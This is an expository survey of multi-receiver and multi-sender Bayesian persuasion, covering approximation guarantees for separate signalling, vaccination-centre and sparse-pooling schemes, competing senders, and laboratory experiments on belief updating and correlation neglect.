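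With two states, the sender can reach the 1 − 1/e guarantee with a scheme that doesn't depend on its objective. The scheme always recommends adoption to a receiver in the state where adopting is good for them. In the other state, it recommends adoption with the highest probability that obedience allows, called the receiver's persuasion level, and draws independently for each receiver. No obedient scheme recommends adoption to any receiver with higher probability in either state. This scheme is therefore the best of those that draw independently, for every objective that never falls with more adopters. When such an objective is also submodular, the correlation gap gives the 1 − 1/e guarantee.

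The actual loss from separate tosses can be small. Factories A, B and C have persuasion levels 1, 1/4 and 1/10. If the manufacturer can deliver at most two machines and earns 1 for each, the best coordinated scheme sells 1.35 machines on average when the machine is bad. With separate tosses, A always buys, and at least one of the others does with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325, so the average is 1.325. Averaged over good and bad machines, the manufacturer earns 1.55 with separate tosses and 1.567 with the coordinated scheme.

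The loss from ignoring the objective grows with the number of states. The earlier example with three receivers and nine bad states extends to k receivers and k² bad states, of which only k are profitable. A sender who does not know which ones are profitable earns on average 1/k as much as one who does. With N states in total, no objective-free scheme can therefore guarantee more than 1/√(N − 1) of the optimum. That bound is 1/10 for 101 states and about 1/59,000 for 3²⁰ states, as many as 20 three-valued parts produce.

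### Labelling options HIGH or LOW

Here the state is a joint outcome, and each signal depends on one part of it. When every factory had to buy, laboratories that randomized independently succeeded with probability (2/3)^n, so no constant approximation ratio was possible. A single receiver who picks one of n options is easier to persuade, since one good report may be enough.

In their paper on one receiver, Dughmi and Xu give a scheme for independent and identically distributed options, such as the stocks in the earlier example. They take the short linear program in x and y and drop its last line, which requires that some scheme produce the two vectors. The remaining program has only 2m variables for m types, and its value is at least that of the best scheme. The sender solves it, then labels each option separately. Type j has prior probability q_j, and an option of that type gets the label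 HIGH with probability x_j/q_j and LOW otherwise.

Each option is then HIGH with probability 1/n. A HIGH option has the same mix of types as the program's recommended option, and a LOW option has the same mix as the program's other options. The program's obedience condition therefore makes the receiver choose a HIGH option whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. In those cases the sender earns the program's value on average. If the sender's payoffs are never negative, the remaining cases cannot reduce the total, so the sender earns at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

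For the two stocks, the shortened program has value 2/3. The scheme labels every medium stock HIGH, along with a quarter of the low and high ones. At least one stock is HIGH with probability 3/4, and a HIGH stock is medium with probability 2/3, so the investor buys a medium stock with probability 1/2. Under the best joint scheme, that probability is 5/9.

A simpler rule does better here, labelling each stock only as medium or not. A medium stock is then worth 1 + ε to the investor and any other is worth 1 on average, so the investor buys a medium stock whenever there is one, and own-part signalling loses nothing. The simpler rule's advantage grows with the number of options. For the adviser with 20 graduating students, the HIGH/LOW scheme labels only 15 per cent of the short-term achievers HIGH, because it limits HIGH to one student in 20 on average. The company then hires a short-term achiever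 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 99.97 per cent if the labels identify every short-term achiever. The limit on HIGH labels makes the guarantee hold for every prior and every set of non-negative payoffs, but a sender with a particular problem can look for a better rule.

Dughmi and Xu left open whether separate labels also work well when the options have different distributions.

### Service locations

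Mirzavand Boroujeni, Iyer and Cooper (2025), in *Decentralized Signaling Mechanisms*, answer a version of that question in which the options may differ but the sender's objective is simpler. A county wants each resident to get vaccinated at one of K centres and does not mind which. A resident's payoff from visiting a centre depends on the centre's state, such as its waiting time, and staying at home gives 0. The county could collect the data and publish one recommendation, or let each centre post information about itself.

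The usual simplification merges all signals that lead to the same action. With separate centres, the merged scheme may no longer consist of separate reports, because merging requires someone who sees all the signals. Mirzavand Boroujeni and colleagues instead simplify each centre's report, replacing it with "come" if it makes a visit worthwhile on its own and with "stay away" otherwise. Because the states are independent, one centre's report doesn't change a resident's belief about another centre. A resident therefore goes out exactly when at least one centre posts "come".

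Let T_k be the highest probability with which centre k could attract a resident if it were the only centre. Finding T_k is the prosecutor's problem again. The best set of separate reports has each centre solve its own problem, and the resident visits some centre with probability

```
1 − (1 − T1)(1 − T2) ... (1 − TK)
```

With 20 centres and three possible states each, computing a separate signal for each centre takes 20 programs of six variables each, whereas computing a coordinated recommendation takes one program with about 73 billion variables.

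To compare the two, let t_k be the probability that the best coordinated scheme sends the resident to centre k, and let t be the sum of these probabilities. Centre k could match t_k on its own. It would look at its own state, average the coordinated scheme's recommendation over the other centres' states, and post "come" with the resulting probability. So T_k is at least t_k, and

```
1 − Πk (1 − Tk)  ≥  1 − Πk (1 − tk)  ≥  1 − (1 − t/K)^K  ≥  [1 − (1 − 1/K)^K] t
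```

The second step holds because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The third holds because the expression is concave in t and equals 0 at t = 0, so for t between 0 and 1 it is at least t times its value at t = 1. Separate reports therefore keep at least 3/4 of the coordinated value with two centres, 19/27 with three and about 0.63 with any number.

No constant better than 3/4 is possible. Suppose there are two centres, and visiting a good one is worth 99 while visiting a bad one costs 1. Each is good with probability 0.501 per cent, so at least one is good 1 per cent of the time. A coordinated scheme names a good centre if there is one and a random centre otherwise, so the resident breaks even and always goes. A centre acting alone can attract the resident with probability 0.501, so separate reports succeed with probability 1 − 0.499², or about 0.751.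 Revealing both states succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and revealing nothing never succeeds. As the value of a good centre rises and good centres become correspondingly rarer, the success probability of separate reports approaches 3/4.

If the county prefers some centres to others, solving the K programs separately is no longer optimal. The same ratio still holds if no centre would attract residents without information. Each "come" report then leaves the resident exactly indifferent, so the proof can assume that a resident who sees several such reports picks the centre the county likes best. To avoid relying on this assumption, the county could make its preferred centres' reports slightly more reliable.

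### Correlated locations

When the centres' states are correlated, one centre's report also changes what a resident believes about the others, so the problem no longer splits into K separate programs. Mirzavand Boroujeni and colleagues show that the sender can still achieve 1/K of the coordinated scheme's value. The sender picks the centre that the coordinated scheme recommends most often, and the other centres send no signal. The chosen centre simulates the others' states, given its own, and posts "come" whenever the coordinated scheme would have recommended it.

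They also construct a prior under which separate reports cannot do much better. With probability 1/(K + 1) the day is good, meaning that one random centre is excellent and worth K, while the others are mediocre and worth −1. Otherwise the day is bad, meaning that one random centre is mediocre and the others are disastrous. A coordinated sender always names the best centre. The resident then gains K with probability 1/(K + 1) and loses 1 with probability K/(K + 1), which breaks even on average, so the resident goes every time.

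A mediocre centre cannot tell which kind of day it is, and on a bad day the resident comes only if it posts "safe". Suppose mediocre centres post "safe" with probability z and excellent ones always do. On a good day, the resident sees a single "safe" if the excellent centre posts it and all K − 1 mediocre ones stay silent, which has probability (1 − z)^(K−1). On a bad day, the resident sees a single "safe" if the lone mediocre centre posts it, which has probability z. The gain and loss from a visit exactly offset the odds of the two kinds of day, so a resident who sees a single "safe" comes only if z is at most (1 − z)^(K−1). For large K, this limits z to the order of (log K)/K, and the overall chance of a visit falls with it.

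| Centres | Independent states: guaranteed share | Correlated states: guaranteed share | Correlated states: limit on any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 5% |

The payoffs in this example are positively correlated when there are four or more centres. Whether negative correlation allows a better guarantee is an open question.

### Adding up the parts

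A receiver may care about a total instead of a single option. For example, an investor cares about a project's overall profit, which combines engineering costs and market demand, and different teams may estimate the two. In the worked comparison's example from Jia and colleagues, where each of two numbers is 1 or −2, a coordinated sender succeeds with probability 3/4 and separate sources with probability at most 3/5.

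The figure is 3/5 because one source is silent. The silent source's number has an expected value of −1/2, so the other source's number must average +1/2 after a favourable report for the expected sum to reach 0. That source can therefore include only a fifth of its −2 cases in the favourable report, which gives an average of (1/2 − 2/10)/(6/10) = 1/2.

Suppose instead that the receiver could pick either number and collect it, or decline both. Each source could then send a favourable report with probability 3/4, covering every 1 and half of the −2s. At least one would do so with probability 15/16, whereas a coordinated sender would succeed every time. An unfavourable report does no harm here, because the receiver ignores that number and considers the other number. When the receiver adds the numbers up, an unfavourable report on one lowers the total and can cancel a favourable report on the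 other.

Jia and colleagues show that the loss can be much larger than in the example above. Suppose the first number is 11 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise 0, the second is 0.99 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0, and the receiver acts if the expected sum is at least 1. When only the second number is positive, the sum is 0.01 short of 1. A sender who sees both numbers can send the same message whenever the sum is positive. The rare 11s raise the average sum in these states to just above 1, so the receiver acts about 10 per cent of the time.

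The first source has no information about when the second number is positive. Its own number has an expected value of 0.0011, so 11 per cent of the time it can send a report that raises this expected value to 0.01. The report coincides with a positive second number in only 1.1 per cent of cases, and no pair of separate reports achieves more than 1.2 per cent. In general, if a coordinated sender succeeds with probability q, separate sources may succeed with a probability arbitrarily close to q², so they cannot guarantee any constant share of the coordinated sender's success probability, even when there are only two of them.

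The two kinds of receiver differ because the probabilities of independent events combine differently for each. A receiver who picks the best option acts if any source succeeds, and the probability of that is close to the sum of the sources' probabilities of success when these are small. A receiver who adds up the parts may act only when two independent events both occur, and the probability of that is the product of their probabilities.

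### Sparse pooling

With n sources, a simple scheme has each of them send a favourable report covering the top share q of its values. The receiver acts whenever all n reports are favourable, which has probability q^n. For 20 sources and q = 1/2, that is about one in a million. The main result of Jia and colleagues is that the sender can always keep at least q²/36, or 1/144 in this case, for any number of independent sources. They call the method sparse pooling, because usually at most one source sends a vague favourable report while the others reveal their numbers exactly. For a receiver who acts when the expected sum reaches a cutoff, it works as follows:

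1. For each source, find a level that the total of all the other numbers reaches with probability at least q/3. The source's target is the cutoff minus this level.
2. Find the source's capacity, which is the largest share of its top values that still averages at least the target.
3. If the capacities add up to q/6 or more, scale them down until they add up to exactly q/6. Each source sends a favourable report covering that share of its top values and otherwise reveals its number.
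4. If they add up to less than q/6, all the sources reveal their numbers.

In the third step, the sources' chances of sending a favourable report add up to q/6. When a source sends one, the others' total is high enough with probability at least q/3, and another source also sends a favourable report with probability at most q/6. So with probability at least q/3 − q/6 = q/6, it is the only favourable report and the receiver acts. Overall, the receiver therefore acts with probability at least (q/6)(q/6) = q²/36.

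The fourth step works because single large values contribute little to the coordinated sender's success when the capacities are small, so that success must come mostly from moderate values that add up. Jia and colleagues prove that in this case the true sum reaches the cutoff by itself with probability above q²/36.

The constant guarantee is weak when there are few sources. With q = 3/4, it is only 1/64, which is less than the simple scheme's q^n for up to 14 sources. If the receiver's probability of acting rises gradually with the expected sum, instead of jumping at a cutoff, the guarantee is q²/144. When each part's distribution is given as an explicit list, a sender can compute in polynomial time schemes that come arbitrarily close to these guarantees. The sum may have exponentially many possible values, but the method needs only their approximate probabilities.

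Signalling each part separately can lose a constant fraction even when a coordinated sender almost always succeeds. Suppose nine numbers are each 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0, and the receiver acts when the expected sum is at least 10. The average sum is 9, so a coordinated sender can raise the receiver's expectation to exactly 10 with probability 0.9. Revealing all the numbers gets the receiver to act 61 per cent of the time. No separate reports can exceed 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, by an inequality that Uriel Feige conjectured and two groups proved in 2026. With more numbers of the same kind, the coordinated sender's success rate approaches 1, while separate reports are still limited to 63 per cent.

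### When the response is unknown

The sender may not know the receiver's cutoff, and would then want a single scheme that works for every cutoff, like the objective-free scheme for two states. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, each source reveals its number half the time. Otherwise it privately draws a level j, with probability proportional to 1/(j(j + 1)), and follows the sparse-pooling rule designed for q = 1/2^j. For any ε > 0, this guarantees an approximation ratio of a constant times q^(2+ε) whatever the cutoff, where the constant depends only on ε.

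No single scheme can guarantee a constant times q² for every cutoff and every number of sources. If the cutoff equals the average sum, the receiver always acts when the sources reveal nothing. A very high cutoff requires many favourable reports at once, but each source that sometimes sends one must lower the receiver's expectations the rest of the time, which pushes the expected sum below the lower cutoff. If all the sources use the same random level, even one that the receiver sees, the loss beyond q² shrinks to a logarithmic factor.

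### Where the guarantee for sums fails

The guarantee for sums holds only when the parts are independent. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the two numbers are (0, 9) with probability 0.05, (8, −9) with probability 0.45 and (0, −9) with probability 0.5. The sums are 9, −1 and −9. A coordinated sender sends one message in the first two states, where the sum averages 0, and the receiver acts half the time.

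Separate sources cannot single out those two states, because the first source sees 0 in the first and third states and the second source sees −9 in the second and third. If the second source makes −9 look like 9 often enough to cover the second state, it does so equally often in the third, where acting is worth −9. The receiver then acts at most 15 per cent of the time. Replacing the 9s with 99s and adjusting the probabilities to match lowers this limit to 1.5 per cent, while the coordinated sender still succeeds half the time.

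The payoff also has to be a sum. Jia and colleagues consider n fair coins and a receiver whose payoff is the number of heads, capped at n/2, plus a tiny bonus if every coin lands heads. The receiver acts if the expected payoff reaches a threshold very slightly above n/2. A sender who signals about all the coins together can use one signal for the half of the states with the most heads. Each of these states gives a payoff of at least n/2, and the bonus raises the average just enough, so the receiver acts half the time. If the sender reports on each coin separately, any real doubt about whether half the coins landed heads lowers the expected payoff by more than the bonus raises it. The probability that the receiver acts is then at most e^(−n/128). This bound is below 1/2 only when there are at least 89 coins, but with 1,280 coins it is less than one in 20,000. Submodular payoffs lie between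 sums and payoffs of this kind, and it is not known whether they allow a guarantee that does not depend on n.

### Several experts on one fact

The sources may also have separate evidence about the same fact. *Decentralized Persuasion*, by Itai Arieli, Ronen Gradwohl and Yishu Zeng, studies this case with several senders who share a goal and receive signals that are independent once the state is fixed. As Mirzavand Boroujeni and colleagues describe the results, separate senders cannot match a fully informed one unless a single partly informed sender already could. With two states and enough senders, they can secure a constant share, which depends on the prior. The vaccination centres would fit this framework only as a problem with exponentially many states, so the two-state guarantee does not cover them.

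Arieli, Gradwohl and Zeng also find that the senders can recover the full value if they share randomness that the receiver does not see. The prosecutor's example suggests why. Suppose many forensic experts each have weak evidence, and all of it together almost reveals whether the defendant is guilty. The experts share a coin toss that the judge does not see. On heads, each ignores the evidence and draws a random result as if the defendant were guilty, and on tails, each reports honestly. A guilty defendant then always looks guilty, and an innocent one does half the time, which is almost exactly the prosecutor's best scheme. If each expert tossed a separate coin, about half of the reports on an innocent defendant would be honest, and with enough reports the judge could tell the two cases apart.

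### Competing senders

The separate sources so far have followed one designer's plan, but sellers who each know the quality of their own product are rivals. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies a buyer who gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 from a bad one and buys from at most one of two sellers. When the products' qualities are independent under the prior, each seller's report affects only the buyer's belief about that seller's product. The sellers still affect each other because the buyer compares the two products.

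Competition does not necessarily make sellers honest. Suppose each product is good with probability 1/3 and one seller reports truthfully. If the other does too, and the buyer breaks ties at random, each makes a sale with probability 5/18. If the second seller instead uses the prosecutor's scheme, its product looks acceptable with probability 2/3. It then makes a sale whenever its product looks acceptable and the rival's is bad, which has probability 4/9.

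Teja and colleagues prove that a buyer who commits to a purchasing rule before the sellers choose their reports can make full honesty an equilibrium under any prior and get the highest possible payoff. In this example, it is enough to buy only when certain that the product is good, because a seller then gains nothing from vague reports. But the buyer has to be able to keep to the rule even when a product is probably good and buying it would be worthwhile.

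Listening to fewer senders can also help the receiver. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a policymaker must decide on a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and two experts know which it is. Each expert has a 1 per cent chance of being unbiased and otherwise always wants the policy to go ahead. The policymaker gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. If the policymaker hears both experts, there is an equilibrium in which biased experts always recommend the policy, and the policymaker's expected payoff is about 0.51.

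If the policymaker can hear only one expert, and chooses after seeing how each has committed to report, the payoff is 1 in every equilibrium. An expert who would otherwise be passed over can copy the rival's scheme and add honest reports for the cases in which its own interest matches the policymaker's. The policymaker then prefers that expert, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. This argument requires some uncertainty about the experts' preferences. If both are certain to be biased, both can always recommend the policy, and the policymaker, who has no better information, is willing to follow the recommendation.

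## Experiments: how people and solvers handle joint distributions

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that receivers know the prior, understand the scheme and apply Bayes' rule without error. Economists have tested these assumptions in the laboratory, mostly with one receiver and a state with two possible values.

### The prosecutor's problem with coloured balls

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (*Rules and Commitment in Communication*, 2019) gave 70 students at New York University a version of the prosecutor's problem. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. Before a computer draws a ball, the sender uses sliders to set how often each colour leads to a "red" or a "blue" message. The receiver sees these settings and the message, then guesses the colour. A correct guess earns the receiver $2, and a guess of red earns the sender $2 whatever the ball's colour. In theory, the sender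 should report "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. The students played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

A receiver who applied Bayes' rule would always guess red when red was more likely than blue. The students guessed red 57 per cent of the time in that case, and 11 per cent of the time when red was less likely. The label on the message also affected their guesses, although in theory it should not. When red was at least as likely as blue, they guessed red 62 per cent of the time after a "red" message and 38 per cent after a "blue" one.

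Most of this behaviour was systematic. Nearly nine in ten receivers had a personal cutoff that explained more than 80 per cent of their guesses, but the cutoffs varied widely, and only a quarter of them were within five percentage points of the cutoff Bayes' rule implies.

A scheme that leaves the receiver exactly indifferent does worse when receivers' cutoffs vary. Suppose half of all judges convict when guilt is 50 per cent likely and the other half need it to be two thirds likely. With the usual scheme, the prosecutor then wins only 1/3 of cases, the same as by telling the truth. If the scheme instead makes guilt two thirds likely after a "guilty" report, every judge who gets that report convicts, and the prosecutor wins 1/2. Fréchette and colleagues estimated what senders would have earned against their actual receivers, and found that the most profitable scheme was somewhat more honest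 than the theoretical one. They report that in two other experiments, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, receivers at exactly even odds chose what the sender wanted only about half the time.

The sampling schemes rely on receivers accepting a loss of up to ε, but many of these students declined guesses that were better for them. A sender who addresses people like them would need to tighten the obedience conditions instead of relaxing them.

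The senders' choices also varied. About 35 per cent hid part of the truth, roughly as the theory predicts. Another 24 per cent revealed almost nothing, and most of the rest revealed nearly everything.

A later version of the paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), tests commitment with 384 students, each in one of six treatments. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly revise the message, but the revision took effect only with a known probability. In half of the treatments the sender could send any message, and in the other half the sender could withhold the colour but not misreport it. The table shows how much information senders conveyed, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses of an ideal Bayesian receiver.

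| Chance that the original scheme applies | Misreporting allowed: predicted | Misreporting allowed: observed | Only withholding allowed: predicted | Only withholding allowed: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed the amount of information conveyed in the predicted direction under both rules, but by less than predicted. With full commitment the two rules should give the same result, because a sender who cannot misreport can use silence as the vague message, but the observed figures were 0.34 and 0.77. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment power. Senders chose uninformative schemes when they could misreport and revealed too much when they could not. Software could do the sender's calculation, so the receivers'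 errors are the more lasting problem for algorithmic persuasion.

### Two receivers, public and private messages

*Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) studies two receivers who affect each other's payoffs. Each decides whether to invest, and the state is good or bad with equal probability. A receiver who does not invest gets 170 points.

In one version, the investments compete. If both receivers invest, each gets 210 points in the good state and 20 in the bad one. A lone investor gets 260 in the good state and 70 in the bad one. A misled receiver therefore loses less in the bad state if the other stays out. A private scheme that always recommends investing in the good state can also recommend it to one receiver at a time in the bad state, so that each receives the recommendation in 34 per cent of bad cases. A public scheme can recommend investing in only 23 per cent of bad cases. In both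 schemes, following a recommendation to invest earns a receiver between four and five points more on average than staying out. In the other version, the investments reinforce each other, and the public scheme is better for the sender.

In an experiment with 432 participants in Amsterdam and Munich, a computer played the sender. Each participant saw three schemes, one of which recommended investment too often to be persuasive. Participants followed between 78 and 90 per cent of the recommendations that they should follow in theory, and 66 per cent under the unpersuasive scheme. The obedience condition therefore predicted behaviour fairly well, though participants followed the unpersuasive scheme far more often than the theory predicts.

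Public messages did better than predicted. When investments reinforced each other, public messages raised investment by 9 percentage points compared with private ones, more than the theory implies. When investments competed, private messages should have raised investment by about 4 points, but there was no significant difference. Ziegler gives two reasons. Behaviour was noisier with private messages because each receiver had to guess what the other had heard. Receivers also invested less after bad advice that the other receiver had not been given, which suggests that they disliked unequal treatment.

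Only the second reason clearly applies to the adoption model without externalities, where receivers don't need to guess what others heard. The best private schemes in that model often treat receivers unequally. For example, the fellowship adviser recommends every weak student to exactly one of the two programmes. If programmes resent being the one that gets the bad advice, private letters could have a smaller advantage than calculated. Ziegler's experiment does not test this case.

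In a second experiment with 360 participants, 120 acted as senders and chose among the same schemes. They used public messages in 55 per cent of rounds, and more often when the investments reinforced each other. Their median choice was the scheme that is theoretically optimal for a selfish sender, but they underestimated how many receivers would refuse aggressive recommendations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

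Receivers who see several messages also have to work out how the messages are related. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people can do this. Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent signal about the number, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these signals. Another group saw the first signal and its average with each of the others, in this example 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

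Both groups had the same information, because anyone who sees 12 and 10.5 can recover the 9. The best estimate is the average of the four original signals, 7.75. Averaging the messages directly counts the 12 several times and gives 9.88. The median estimate was 8 in the group that saw the signals and 9.1 in the group that saw the averages. (The true number was 10, so the mistake happened to help here. It causes no error on average, but makes estimates swing too much.)

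The main treatments had 234 participants, who each made ten estimates. Enke and Zimmermann score each estimate from 0, if the participant fully corrects for the overlap, to 1, if they ignore it. Seeing averages raised the score by 0.38. The scores clustered near 0 and near 1, so many participants made either a nearly complete correction or none. Tripling the payment made people take longer but did not reduce the error. The size of the effect varied between versions of the experiment. Among people who saw averages, the median score was 0.68 in the baseline and 0.24 in a version that let them start whenever they had finished the instructions, according to Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix.

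Further treatments showed that people could do the calculation but often did not notice that they needed to. The mistake disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages. When the researchers kept two computers but sent four overlapping messages, the score rose by 0.34, although the arithmetic was no harder. Showing the same people both kinds of problem, which drew attention to the difference, lowered the score by 0.25.

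A standard persuasive scheme largely avoids this problem, because each receiver hears one recommendation and has nothing to combine. The risk is greater when one receiver reads reports from many sources. In the example of the forensic experts with weak evidence, a hidden coin toss decides whether they report honestly or as if the defendant were guilty. If they ignore the evidence three quarters of the time, a judge who understands the scheme never convicts, because a defendant who looks guilty is guilty only 40 per cent of the time. But a judge who treats thousands of slightly incriminating reports as independent becomes almost certain of guilt. The experts then win a conviction in 5/6 of cases, compared with at most 2/3 against a judge who reasons correctly.

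### Treating linked parts as separate

Enke and Zimmermann's signals were all about one number. In a joint outcome, the parts of the state may themselves be correlated, as with the returns on two shares. Enke and Zimmermann cite studies of this case by Kallir and Sonsino and by Eyster and Weizsäcker. Senkov and Kerman cite the same studies as evidence that people underestimate or ignore correlation. They then work out who gains from this mistake and how a sender should advise a naive receiver who makes it.

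In their example, a company decides whether to continue a project and cares only about profit. A consultant designs the research and wants the project to continue exactly when it is sustainable. Each gets a payoff of 1 for the outcome they want and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table adds a variant with the opposite correlation.

| Project | True probability | Company's belief | Variant: true probability |
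|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable and loss-making | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.41 |
| Unsustainable and profitable | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.24 |
| Sustainable and loss-making | 0.20 | 0.245 | 0.29 |
| Sustainable and profitable | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.06 |

If the company knows the true probabilities, the consultant recommends continuing every sustainable project and a third of the unsustainable but profitable ones. The consultant's expected payoff is 0.95, and the company's is 0.70, the same as with no advice. If the company assumes independence, it underestimates how likely sustainable projects are to be profitable, so the consultant must recommend continuing 72 per cent of the unsustainable but profitable projects to keep the advice persuasive. The consultant's payoff falls to 0.892, and the company's rises to 0.758.

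In the variant, the same mistaken belief makes the company too trusting. With correct beliefs, the consultant's payoff would be 0.77 and the company's 0.70. If the company assumes independence, the consultant can recommend continuing 43 per cent of the sustainable but loss-making projects and no unsustainable ones. The consultant then gets 0.834 and the company 0.636, which is less than the company would get by ignoring the advice.

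Senkov and Kerman prove that, in general, the receiver gains from ignoring the correlation if and only if doing so makes the states in which both sides want the same action seem less likely. In both cases here, those are the states in which the project is sustainable and profitable or unsustainable and loss-making. The company believes their combined probability is 0.56, while the true value is 0.65 in the original example and 0.47 in the variant.

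With several receivers, a sender can exploit their belief in states that never occur. Suppose a machine is either good for both of two factories or bad for both, and good with probability 1/3, but each factory believes that the two outcomes are independent. The manufacturer announces that it will say "buy" to any factory for which the machine is good, and to both factories in three quarters of the cases where it is bad for both. Each factory thinks the machine is bad for both with probability 4/9, so it expects to hear "buy" about a bad machine with probability 1/3, the same as for a good one, and it buys. But the machine is actually bad for both with probability 2/3, so each factory buys a bad machine with probability 1/2. Both buy in 5/6 of cases instead of 2/3, and each loses 1/6 on average.

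The trick works because the message to one factory depends on the other factory's outcome. If each message depended only on that factory's own outcome, the factory's mistake about the correlation would not affect its judgement. Own-part signalling therefore protects such receivers when each cares only about their own part, but the sender often loses a large share of the coordinated payoff.

### Neural networks for several senders

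Numerical solvers are used to find good schemes when exact computation is too hard. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers several senders who all know the state and send independent signals to one receiver. For example, two ride-sharing companies might try to steer the same driver towards different customers.

One equilibrium is often easy to find. If the senders' signals together reveal the receiver's best action, and would still reveal it with any one sender left out, no sender can gain by changing their own signals. With 16 actions and five senders, two possible signals per sender are enough for this. The outcome is ideal for the receiver but may be poor for the senders.

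Finding a better one is hard. Even with two senders, computing one sender's best reply to the other is NP-hard. Hossain and colleagues also prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm.

A sender's payoff also jumps when a tiny change in a scheme makes the receiver switch actions. Between jumps, the payoff is linear in that sender's own scheme. But by the paper's rough estimate, there can be as many as 65,536 linear pieces with only two senders, two signals, two actions and two states.

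Hossain and colleagues therefore train a neural network that can represent the jumps to predict the senders' payoffs from their schemes. They then improve the schemes with the extra-gradient method. In each round, every sender takes a trial step in the direction that raises their predicted payoff. The method recomputes the directions at the trial point and uses them to update the original schemes. This helps because each sender's best direction changes as the others move, so simple gradient steps can cycle without converging.

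The result is a local equilibrium, in which no sender can gain much by slightly changing its scheme. The paper compares these equilibria, on synthetic and real-world problems, with full revelation and with equilibria found using two existing kinds of network, one continuous and one that allows jumps. The new method found equilibria that were better for some senders and worse for none.

A sender might still gain from a large change, so a local equilibrium need not be an equilibrium in the usual sense. Success on particular problems also does not contradict the hardness proofs, which concern the worst case.

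The method also does not remove the difficulty of joint outcomes, because the network takes the senders' schemes as input, and a scheme written as a table has one probability for each pair of state and signal. If the state has 20 three-valued parts and there are two signals, each sender's table has about seven billion entries.

The laboratory evidence is even further from that scale. Fréchette and colleagues and Ziegler used states with two values, and Enke and Zimmermann's participants estimated a single number. Because none of these states had many separate parts, the experiments do not directly test persuasion over exponentially many states. Their receivers were all people, mostly students, and the receiver in Hossain and colleagues' model applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Neither the experiments nor the model provides evidence on how a language model would act as a sender or receiver.
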